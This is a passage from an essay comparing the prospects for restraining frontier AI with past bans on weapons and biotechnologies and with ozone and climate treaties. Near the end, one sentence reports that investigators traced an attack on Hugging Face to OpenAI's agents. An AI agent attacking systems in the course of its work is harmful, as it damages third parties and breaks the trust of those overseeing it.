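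States could try to slow this by restricting research, but research is even easier to hide. About half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, according to evidence in Scher (2026), *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. No known method could find every cluster of that size, so inspectors would have to watch people instead. Scher suggests placing full-time auditors in AI companies, much as American regulators have kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Probably tens of thousands of researchers at most can advance the frontier, which makes this conceivable as long as people rather than AI systems do most of the research.

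AI chips are therefore easier to control than the dead zone suggests, at least while dangerous models need huge data centres. Few factories can make the best chips, and those factories are easy to monitor, so governments could control the supply of new chips before they solve the rest of the problem.

### Eight cases compared

The table applies the four conditions to eight technologies, seven of them from the past hundred years or so.

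| Technology | Line | Benefit given up | Agreement | Visibility of breaches | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Depends on the designer's purpose | Small | Wide | Good once someone uses them | The ban has held so far |
| Chemical weapons | Plain | Small for most armies | Almost universal | Good, with inspections | States destroyed their declared stocks, but Syria broke the ban |
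| Biological weapons | Plain for weapons, blurred for research | Small for most armies | Wide | Poor | Most states complied, but the Soviet Union cheated on a vast scale |
| Nuclear weapons | Plain for use, blurred for making fuel | Very large | Wide but unequal | Good, with inspections | Nine states have them |
| Recombinant DNA | Plain during the pause, graded later | Large but distant | Wide among a few specialists | Fair | Scientists paused, then resumed under safety rules |
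| Human cloning | Plain | Small | Wide | Poor | No confirmed birth |
| Heritable gene editing | Plain | Small so far | Wide | Poor | One scientist is known to have broken the rule |
| British industrial machinery, 1780s to 1840s | Fairly plain | Very large | None abroad | Poor | Smugglers defeated the bans |

The last row is probably the closest to AI. England banned the export of its new machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got machines, blueprints and workers out, and by the 1840s Parliament had given up on the bans. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds no compelling evidence that anyone could have done more than delay such technologies. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) rates AI as harder to control than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on most of eight dimensions, though the ratings are one author's judgments.

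The ban on blinding lasers doesn't draw a clear line. A laser built to disable a camera can also blind a soldier, and the treaty allows it if its designers didn't intend it to blind people. Rivals can't verify what the designers intended. The ban has probably lasted because armies have other ways to put soldiers out of action. Chemical weapons, by contrast, met nearly every condition that makes control easier, including a treaty with regular inspections. Syria joined that treaty in 2013, weeks after its army had killed hundreds of people with sarin, and then attacked towns with chlorine. Investigators proved the attacks, but the risk of being caught didn't deter Syria because Russia protected it from serious punishment.

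**Biological weapons.** The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no provision for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Later attempts to add inspections failed, partly because American drug companies feared for their trade secrets, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes. AI companies have similar secrets. The Soviet programme fits the explanation that bans fail when breaches can be hidden, but that doesn't explain why most other states complied. They may have seen little use for a weapon that could infect their own troops.

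**Nuclear weapons.** The spread of nuclear weapons has been limited despite their large benefits to the states that have them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have them within about a decade. Only nine do today, for reasons that included American protection of allies and pressure from both superpowers. It also helped that inspectors at a reactor learn hardly anything about a country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that inspectors would steal secrets from their nuclear industry, but West Germany still signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

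The superpowers restricted other countries' nuclear weapons much more strictly than their own. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads expired in February 2026 (Help Net Security, *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*). An AI agreement on this pattern would have the United States and China keep frontier models from everyone else while continuing to race each other. They would struggle to get other countries to accept it. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed atomic energy under international control but let the United States keep its own bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this history, cites the warning that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

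**Recombinant DNA.** In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because the experiments might create dangerous microbes. As far as anyone knows, scientists everywhere complied. The following February about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety measures that were stricter for experiments judged riskier. Officials relaxed these rules within a few years, after no harm had appeared, and in 1982 insulin from engineered bacteria went on sale.

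The pause held despite the huge benefits at stake, but it lasted only seven months. The specialists mostly knew one another and depended on public grants, and nobody yet had a product to sell. AI researchers might have managed a similar pause in 2012. The case is good evidence that rivals can accept a short pause, but weak evidence that they could accept a permanent one.

**Cloning and gene editing.** Both technologies have a clear line, the start of a pregnancy with a cloned or edited embryo, but from outside that pregnancy looks like any other. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited embryos in secret, and his work became public in November 2018, after twin girls had been born. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited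 embryo and that none explicitly allowed it.

People have given up little so far by not editing embryos, because parents who carry a genetic disease can usually have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. That may change if editing becomes safe and can do more than testing can. In 2025 the American company Preventive raised about $30 million to study embryo editing. If the explanation is right, pressure on the ban will grow as the benefit grows, even though the line it draws stays the same.

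### Valuable technologies that people gave up

People may underestimate how often restraint works, because a technology that nobody built is easy to overlook. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (2022) argues that states and scientists have abandoned or delayed many technologies that once looked attractive. Katja Grace's *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) lists examples of its own, including nuclear power, geoengineering and some medical research.

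One of her examples is a vaccine against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. From 1979 until the mid-2000s, an American safety rule effectively blocked work on such vaccines. A vaccine would have had enormous benefits, so the size of the benefit can't be all that determines whether a technology is restrained. The people it would have saved didn't know who they were, and the rule took away nothing they already had. No company was earning money from a vaccine either. By contrast, hundreds of millions of people already use AI, and the companies that sell it can pay for lobbyists.

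Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023, even though nuclear power had companies and customers. But Germans could get electricity from other sources, and France could keep its reactors without threatening Germany. A government that gives up frontier AI can't be sure that it will find a substitute or that other countries' AI won't threaten it. These cases are the best evidence that a profitable technology can be restrained, but none of them involved rivals who expected to lose a war or an industry by holding back.

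### Narrow control within AI

Governments and companies have also restrained parts of AI. The clearest comparison comes from an amendment to the EU's AI Act, in force since July 2026. It banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, but postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The high-risk duties will begin in December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

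The same lawmakers thus acted quickly against a product that hardly anyone would defend, but gave way where thousands of firms found the technology useful and the rules complicated. They also delayed the rules because the technical standards firms need to comply weren't ready, though standards take longest to write where the line is unclear. The ban is also weak in a way this explanation would predict, because officials can find an advertised app but can't see someone running an open-weight model at home.

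The United States has shown how fast a government can act against a single company. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Officials could force the withdrawal because the models ran on Anthropic's own servers and the company had to obey American law. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although the official framework was voluntary.

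The administration exercised this control without saying publicly where the line was. In November it was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, The Information reported, so developers couldn't know which model would trigger the next order. A government can surprise a single company with an undisclosed rule, but it can't base an agreement with China on one.

In the third case, Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments, and reported them to the government. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, announced no pause. The companies wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to prevent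 people from using their models to develop new attacks.

Such secrecy is feasible because two companies hold the findings and both would suffer if criminals used them, but it may not last. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, and that research should continue. In the 1990s the American government tried to contain cryptography by treating strong encryption software as a weapon and restricting its export. But programmers spread the software over the internet and businesses needed it for online payments, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions. If other developers are only months behind, secrecy in 2026 would still give engineers some valuable months to replace vulnerable systems.

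Each of the three measures applied to something specific: a type of app, two models, or a set of findings. None required rivals to agree or slowed the development of the next frontier model. The White House accord covered the leading American developers as a group but contained no comparable prohibition.

### How far eight cases can be trusted

Eight cases can't show which of the four conditions matters most, because four conditions that can each be present or absent make 16 combinations. The conditions also influence one another. It is easier to agree to restrict a weapon of little value, and wide agreement makes a line seem clearer. Some of the conditions that seem to explain restraint may also be results of it. After decades of not using gas, armies had no plans or training for it, which made it look less useful than it had in 1915.

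Hindsight makes the fit look even better, because anyone who rates the benefit of human cloning as small already knows that hardly anyone has tried it. The available cases are a biased sample, since treaties leave more records than unwritten restraint does. The table also omits other causes. Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement*, as New Books Network summarises it, argues that changes of leadership and social unrest can open the way to arms control. If so, two governments might reach an AI agreement that looked impossible a year earlier, without any change in the technology.

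A fairer test would rate technologies before anyone knows how they turn out. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of life, because immune systems might fail to recognise them. Nobody can make one yet. There is a clear line between making one and not making one, the benefit looks small and agreement among specialists is wide, but a laboratory could work on it undetected. If mirror bacteria follow the pattern of human cloning, restraint should mostly hold. If several laboratories go ahead anyway, a clear line and a small benefit offer less protection than the older cases suggest.

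## How climate policy compares

States have mostly restrained weapons and laboratory techniques that few people used every day. Fossil fuels are closer to AI because billions of people depend on them. The damage they cause builds up gradually, and governments have tried for more than thirty years to limit it.

### Harm one ton at a time

At today's rate, the world emits about 200 billion tons of carbon dioxide every five years, which raises peak warming by about 0.1°C. These figures are from the UN Environment Programme, as summarized in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). One ton therefore adds about half a trillionth of a degree. A person who emits 15 tons a year for 80 years warms the planet by less than a billionth of a degree, and gets heating, travel and food in return.

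Each ton of carbon dioxide emitted melts a car-size chunk of Arctic sea ice, according to e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. Scientists can estimate this tiny effect because warming rises roughly in line with total emissions. Nobody can make a similar estimate of how much one more AI model adds to the danger.

UNEP's latest report, from October 2026, puts greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tons, about the same as in 2024 and more than 50 percent higher than in 1990. Growth has slowed from 1.7 percent a year before 2016 to 0.8 percent since. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tons, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, or 2.6°C if countries kept all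 their latest pledges. The table compares those pledges with what UNEP thinks is necessary.

| Year | Cut from 2025 level if countries keep their pledges | Cut needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 | Cut needed to stay below 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5–8% | 18% | 11% |
| 2035 | 11–15% | 45% | 24% |

### How governments chose the temperature targets

Governments adopted a 2°C limit on global warming although nobody had found a temperature at which danger begins. In 1975 the economist William Nordhaus suggested that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside the range of the last several hundred thousand years. Twenty years later, a council that advises the German government turned a similar idea into a limit. It took the highest average global temperature of the recent geological past, 16.1°C, and added a margin of half a degree, chosen by judgment. The result was about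 2°C above the pre-industrial temperature. European environment ministers adopted 2°C in 1996, and the UN climate talks accepted it in 2010.

Small island states, which feared that rising seas would cover them, pressed for a warming limit of 1.5°C. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. They asked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, for a special report on the effects of 1.5°C only after setting these goals. The lower target matters because 1.5°C would destroy at least 70 percent of coral reefs and 2°C would destroy 99 percent, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. But the damage keeps increasing as temperatures rise, with no single threshold at which it suddenly becomes severe.

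The targets have still helped. Scientists can convert a temperature target into a budget of remaining emissions, and governments can use that budget to set a date for net zero, when they will emit no more than they remove. According to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming*, net-zero pledges now cover about 70 percent of emissions, and projected warming has fallen by about 1°C since 2015. The fall may be slightly larger, because Dawn reports that the world was heading for around 4°C at the time of the Paris Agreement. Part of the fall is also due to cheap solar and wind power.

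The 1.5°C limit has worked badly as a bright line. It refers to an average over decades, so 2024, the first full year above 1.5°C, did not officially breach it. UNEP now accepts that the world will exceed the limit, and compares pledges with a path that peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and comes back down by 2100, partly by removing about 320 billion tons of carbon dioxide from the air. Pledges for 2035 fall 16 billion tons short of this path, but would have fallen 25 billion tons short of the path UNEP used a year earlier. UNEP explains the change openly, but the change alone shrank the gap by more than a third.

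A climate campaigner writes in *Notes from the other existential risk* (2026) that many people came to see 1.5°C of warming as a cliff edge, so the movement had to explain in 2024 that the fight wasn't lost. The campaigner sees the same habit in arguments about when artificial general intelligence will arrive.

Whatever the number, a temperature target also has the flaw that it applies to the whole world without setting a limit for each country. Similarly, if a city limited only the average speed of all its drivers to 50 kilometres an hour, no driver could break the rule alone, so the police could not fine anyone.

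### Free riding and carbon lock-in

The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that each ton of carbon dioxide emitted does about $190 of harm worldwide. Suppose a country suffers a tenth of that harm and can avoid emitting a ton for $50. The world would gain $140, but the country would pay $50 to save itself $19. If ten such countries each avoided a ton, each would pay $50 and save $190. All ten would therefore want an agreement to do this, but each would do better if the other nine kept to the agreement while it did not cut its own emissions.

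Past investment makes emissions harder to cut. Arthur had applied the idea of increasing returns to technologies, and in *Understanding Carbon Lock-in* (2000) Gregory Unruh extended it to the institutions around them. In electricity, for example, regulators let power companies earn a return on the plants they build, which encourages much the same cycle of new plants and growing demand that Collingridge described. Engineers, unions, banks and ministries all come to depend on this cycle. Unruh concluded that cleaner technologies may fail to spread even when they would save money.

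Dan Tong and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the world's existing power plants, factories and vehicles would emit about 658 billion tons of carbon dioxide if they ran for their usual lifetimes. By UNEP's rule of thumb, those emissions would warm the planet by another third of a degree Celsius, even if nobody builds another coal plant.

A coal plant can run for 40 years, while companies typically expect to use AI chips for about five or six. If a government limited new chips, the existing stock would therefore wear out within a decade. It would take longer to rebuild the skills people had lost by relying on AI and to undo the changes offices had made to use it.

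Lock-in can also help the cleaner technology once it gets started. German subsidies in the 2000s created a market for solar panels, manufacturers learned to make them cheaply, and China now makes over 80 percent of them. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* presents this history as encouraging, because decades of slow, dull work made solar power cheaper than coal. An equivalent for AI would be a safer kind of system that customers preferred because it was also cheaper or better.

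Climate policies are easier to reverse than the construction of power stations. *Is Climate Change Ungovernable?* argues that major emitters will probably keep reversing their climate policies, as some already have. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* estimated that the latest withdrawal would cancel about 0.1°C of progress in limiting warming.

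### What scientific agreement achieved

John Cook and colleagues (2013) examined the abstracts of 11,944 climate papers. About a third took a position on whether people are causing global warming, and 97 percent of those attributed the warming to people. A larger review in 2021 found that the figure was above 99 percent. AI researchers have no comparable consensus on the dangers of AI.

Climate scientists also have a track record. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 projections of warming published between 1970 and 2007 and found that 14 matched measured temperatures after correcting for actual emissions. Forecasts of AI have no such record, and their dates shift by decades when the question is worded differently.

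Yet governments have been slow to control emissions. An American scientific panel estimated in 1979 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and today's best estimate of about 3°C is in the middle of that range. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and annual emissions have grown by more than half since then. Even after scientists identified the cause of the warming, governments had to decide who should pay to stop it.

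Governments weighed the science according to what action would cost them. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, compares the treaties on ozone and climate. In the 1980s Britain led the opposition to controls on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. A British company was one of the largest producers of these chemicals, and European leaders accused the Americans of scaremongering. On climate, Britain supported controls while the United States resisted them. Britain could promise cuts at little cost because its emissions had already fallen by 1997, but the United States faced the highest costs and found the treaty unfair.

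Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, in September 1987, before the science was settled. A major review in 1986 had warned of large ozone losses, but the panel that confirmed the main cause of the hole over Antarctica did not report until 1988. Governments therefore did not need a scientific consensus to agree on the ozone treaty, and consensus has not been enough on its own to secure climate policy.

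That is a reason for modest hopes about a consensus on AI. Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested in October 2023 that oversight could start with a body like the IPCC. Such a body could give rival governments facts they both accept, and make it harder for either to use doubt as an excuse. But a government that expects to lose a great deal by slowing down would still have a reason to refuse.

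The comparison with climate policy may be too pessimistic about what scientific agreement can achieve. Climate scientists agreed about damage that would mostly arrive decades later. If AI researchers agreed just as firmly that their work might kill everyone within five years, officials would have to consider the risk to their own lives. Nobody knows, either, how high emissions would be today if climate scientists still disagreed.

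### Montreal, Kyoto and Paris

The climate treaties had less success than the Montreal Protocol, which restricted the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. The protocol first required a 50 percent cut in CFCs by 1998, and governments soon strengthened it to a complete phase-out.

| | Montreal (1987) | Kyoto (1997) | Paris (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
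| Limits | CFCs and related chemicals | Greenhouse gases from rich countries | Whatever each country pledges |
| Substitutes | Cheap and nearly ready | Expensive at the time | Increasingly cheap |
| Poorer countries | Cuts after a ten-year delay, with financial help | No limits | Their own pledges |
| Trade penalties | Yes | No | No |
| Result | Emissions of these chemicals fell by over 95% | The United States stayed out and world emissions rose | On course for 2.6 to 2.8°C |

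Sunstein argues that the main reason for the difference is what the United States stood to gain. The next table gives the EPA's estimates from the time, in 1985 dollars.

| | Ozone lost by 2050 | Ozone lost by 2100 | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 15.7% | 50% | – | – |
| The United States acts alone | 10.4% | 49% | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
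| Other countries join the treaty | 1.9% | 1.2% | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |

If the United States had cut its ozone-depleting emissions alone, the benefits to the country would have been 65 times the cost, mainly from preventing skin cancer. The EPA's estimates are easy to dispute because they count cancers as far ahead as 2165, but the benefits would have exceeded the cost even if the EPA had overstated them tenfold. Other countries' emissions would still have left the ozone layer almost as thin by 2100 as if the United States had done nothing, but the country would have had several decades of better protection before then.

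The Kyoto Protocol looked like a bad bargain for the United States. Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer thought it would most likely cost the country $325 billion, and influential studies put the benefits to Americans far lower. In July 1997, months before the negotiators met in Kyoto, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would seriously harm the economy or that set no limits for developing countries. Several other countries accepted targets they could meet with little effort. Russia promised not to exceed its 1990 level of emissions, although its emissions had already fallen 30 percent below that.

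The economist Scott Barrett emphasizes enforcement and leakage more than Sunstein does. Leakage occurs when a polluting activity moves to a country without limits on it. Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Once most large markets had joined, a producer outside the treaty had few customers left, so moving production to a non-member country was no longer profitable.

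Carbon is harder to police this way because making almost any product emits some. The European Union has begun to charge importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and cement, and developing countries resent it. The charge was one of the disputes at the UN climate talks in Antalya in November 2026. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that governments there failed to agree on their planned "pact". *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), published by an advocacy network critical of rich countries, says the talks broke down because the EU insisted on mentioning a move away from fossil fuels.

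Critics think Sunstein relies too much on national totals of costs and benefits. Daniel Magraw argued in a 2008 response that Sunstein played down the differences between ozone depletion and climate change, and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* adds that national policy doesn't always follow the country's overall costs and benefits. The behaviour of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, fits this objection. In the 1970s one of its executives told senators that the ozone theory was "purely speculative". In 1986, after making progress on substitutes it could sell worldwide, the company supported an international freeze. The treaty was cheap for the United States and attractive to DuPont, so this case doesn't show which mattered more.

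### Which treaty AI resembles

AI looks like CFCs if one counts the producers and like fossil fuels if one counts the users.

| | CFCs in 1987 | Fossil fuels | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | A few chemical companies | Thousands of companies | A few developers, supplied by fewer chip makers |
| Substitutes | Nearly ready | Costly at first, now often cheap | Today's models, for those content with them |
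| Unit for a treaty | Tons, weighted by damage to ozone | Tons, weighted by warming | None agreed |
| Gain from being ahead | Small | Small | Possibly decisive |
| Gain from restraint alone | Large | Small | Depends on the risk and on rivals |

The small number of producers is the best reason for hope. Governments could restrict chip sales to countries outside an AI agreement, as the Montreal Protocol's members did with CFCs. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, but to stay ahead rather than to enforce an agreement.

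Climate negotiators have a common unit for greenhouse gases, though it is partly a convention. A ton of methane counts as about 28 tons of carbon dioxide if its warming is measured over a century, the period governments chose, but as about 80 tons over twenty years. The unit is useful because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it. AI negotiators could also agree on a unit, such as the number of operations used in training, but it would work less well because the same number could produce a model that forecasts the weather or one that is expert at hacking.

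AI also leaves governments less time to reach agreement than climate change does. Eighteen years passed between the first World Climate Conference in 1979 and the Kyoto Protocol, and another eighteen between Kyoto and the Paris Agreement. Five years of delay at today's emissions adds 0.1°C of warming. AI can change substantially in five years, as ChatGPT had not yet been released five years before December 2026.

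Restraint is harder with AI than in climate policy because the first country to build superintelligence might gain power over everyone else. Burning more coal gives a country cheaper energy, but burning it first brings no such power, so a government considering climate policy mainly worries about paying more than its neighbours.

The last difference could make restraint easier. An official who approves a coal plant will probably be dead before its emissions do most of their damage. An AI catastrophe could kill the developers and the officials who let them proceed, along with everyone else. If the American government believed that its own companies' next step carried a 1 percent chance of killing all 340 million Americans, the expected toll would be 3.4 million deaths. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so the expected loss would be $34 trillion, more than the country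 produces in a year. Avoiding that loss would make stopping worthwhile even without a treaty.

Leakage weakens this argument. If a rival six months behind would take the same risk anyway, stopping alone only postpones it, as an American ban on CFCs would have only postponed the thinning of the ozone layer. But if each project adds its own risk, stopping permanently removes part of the danger. Whether AI is closer to Montreal or to Kyoto therefore depends on whether each project adds its own risk, the same assumption that mattered so much in the race models. Governments also have to believe the 1 percent figure, and few have acted as if they do.

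### Small chances of extreme loss

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that standard cost-benefit analysis can fail when a disaster is unlikely but its damage has no clear upper limit. Suppose scientists think that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has a 50 percent chance of warming the planet by more than 3°C and a 15 percent chance of warming it by more than 4.5°C. Many probability curves fit both estimates. In the table, the thin-tailed curve is a bell curve, and the fat-tailed curve falls off much more slowly.

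| Warming of more than | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 2% | 6% |
| 8°C | 0.03% | 2.7% |
| 10°C | 0.00007% | 1.4% |

At 10°C the two curves differ by a factor of about 20,000. Scientists can't easily tell which is right, because they have little evidence about events that extreme.

The average loss can depend entirely on how quickly the probability falls as losses get larger. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a loss of 1, and each doubling of the loss is half as likely. A loss of 2 then has a 5 percent chance, and a loss of 4 has a 2.5 percent chance. Each level adds 0.1 to the average loss, so the total grows without limit as larger losses are included. If each doubling were only a fifth as likely, all the levels together would add up to about 0.17. In Weitzman's model, the average loss can grow without limit, as in the first case, and people should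 then be willing to pay almost anything to reduce the risk.

Nordhaus and another economist, Robert Pindyck, objected that this result depends on the loss having no limit. In real decisions, people put a finite value on even the end of civilisation. If the largest possible loss in the example is 512, the average loss is 1, and a different maximum gives a different average. Pindyck also pointed out that climate change is one of several possible catastrophes, and a society can't spend nearly everything it has on each one.

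In a 2026 article in Resources, an environmental policy magazine, an energy researcher applies Weitzman's reasoning to AI. The researcher argues that policymakers should build guardrails even if the chance of catastrophe is small, and should start at once because the danger may be only years away.

Most people who worry about AI don't need Weitzman's argument. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent chance of extinction by 2100 works out to an average of about 31 million deaths at today's population, which is already very serious by an ordinary expected-value calculation. The argument matters mainly to people who think the chance is far smaller, and they can reply that they hear many such warnings. AI could also bring extreme gains or prevent some other disaster, so delay carries a small chance of enormous losses. And a government can't use the argument to work out which policy would reduce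 the risk.

### What writers draw from the comparison

The article in Resources draws three more lessons from energy policy. Developers should bring jobs and tax revenue to the towns that host data centres. The government should tax AI profits and put some of the money into a permanent fund, as Norway and Alaska do with oil. The government should also prepare to help workers who lose their jobs.

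These are sensible ways to share the gains, but they could make AI harder to limit. According to the article, people near coal mines and oil fields generally support the industry because it pays for their schools. A national AI fund would give every citizen a similar stake.

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes tradable permits for computing power, modeled on the carbon market that the European Union opened in 2005. Officials there issued too many permits at first and the price crashed, but they later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47 percent. For AI, a regulator would cap the total computing power for high-stakes training runs and require developers to hold permits for their share. Independent evaluators would adjust the requirement for risk. A careful developer might need permits for only half the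 operations in a training run, while a careless one might need permits for twice as many.

The plan rewards safety without requiring anyone to find the point at which AI becomes dangerous. But permit trading suits carbon better than computing power. A ton of carbon does the same harm whoever emits it. If ten developers each hold permits for 10²⁵ operations and one buys the rest, however, it can train a single model with 10²⁶ operations, the kind that worries people most, without any increase in the total. The risk adjustment could prevent this only if evaluators can measure a model's risk before training. Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm" and that developers might split their training runs to avoid the rules.

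The legal scholar Simon Chesterman sees climate policy as a warning for AI. In *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, a 2023 article for Just Security, he argues that those who most want to regulate AI have the least power to do so. The companies that control the technology want to sell it and have the least interest in regulating it. Most states fear that regulation would drive innovation elsewhere, and global institutions handle shared problems such as climate change badly. He proposes an agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants, but notes that governments negotiated that agency when the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still a recent memory.

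His diagnosis has held up fairly well, but states have had more leverage than he suggests. In June 2026, a single order from the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

Chesterman thinks it may take a crisis to change these incentives. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a campaigner, questions whether a crisis would be enough, because Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 changed little. It argues that change also requires a movement to keep up the pressure and ideas ready to replace what fails, and that AI has plenty of policy ideas but no broad movement yet. Climate disasters may be a poor guide to AI crises, since nobody can trace a flood to one company, while investigators traced the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents within weeks.

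Some people reject all or much of the analogy. Those who doubt that AI threatens humanity at all think the comparison makes a speculative fear seem as well founded as the measured physics of climate change. Others think it makes AI look too manageable. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, suspects that both problems lack political will more than technical solutions. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, took a different view of AI in an interview with Reuters in May 2023. He said it is easy to recommend what to do about climate change, because people can stop burning carbon, but it isn't at all clear what to do about AI. A government willing to act on climate can already buy solar panels, whereas one willing to act on AI can slow development but cannot yet obtain a superintelligence that it knows to be safe.
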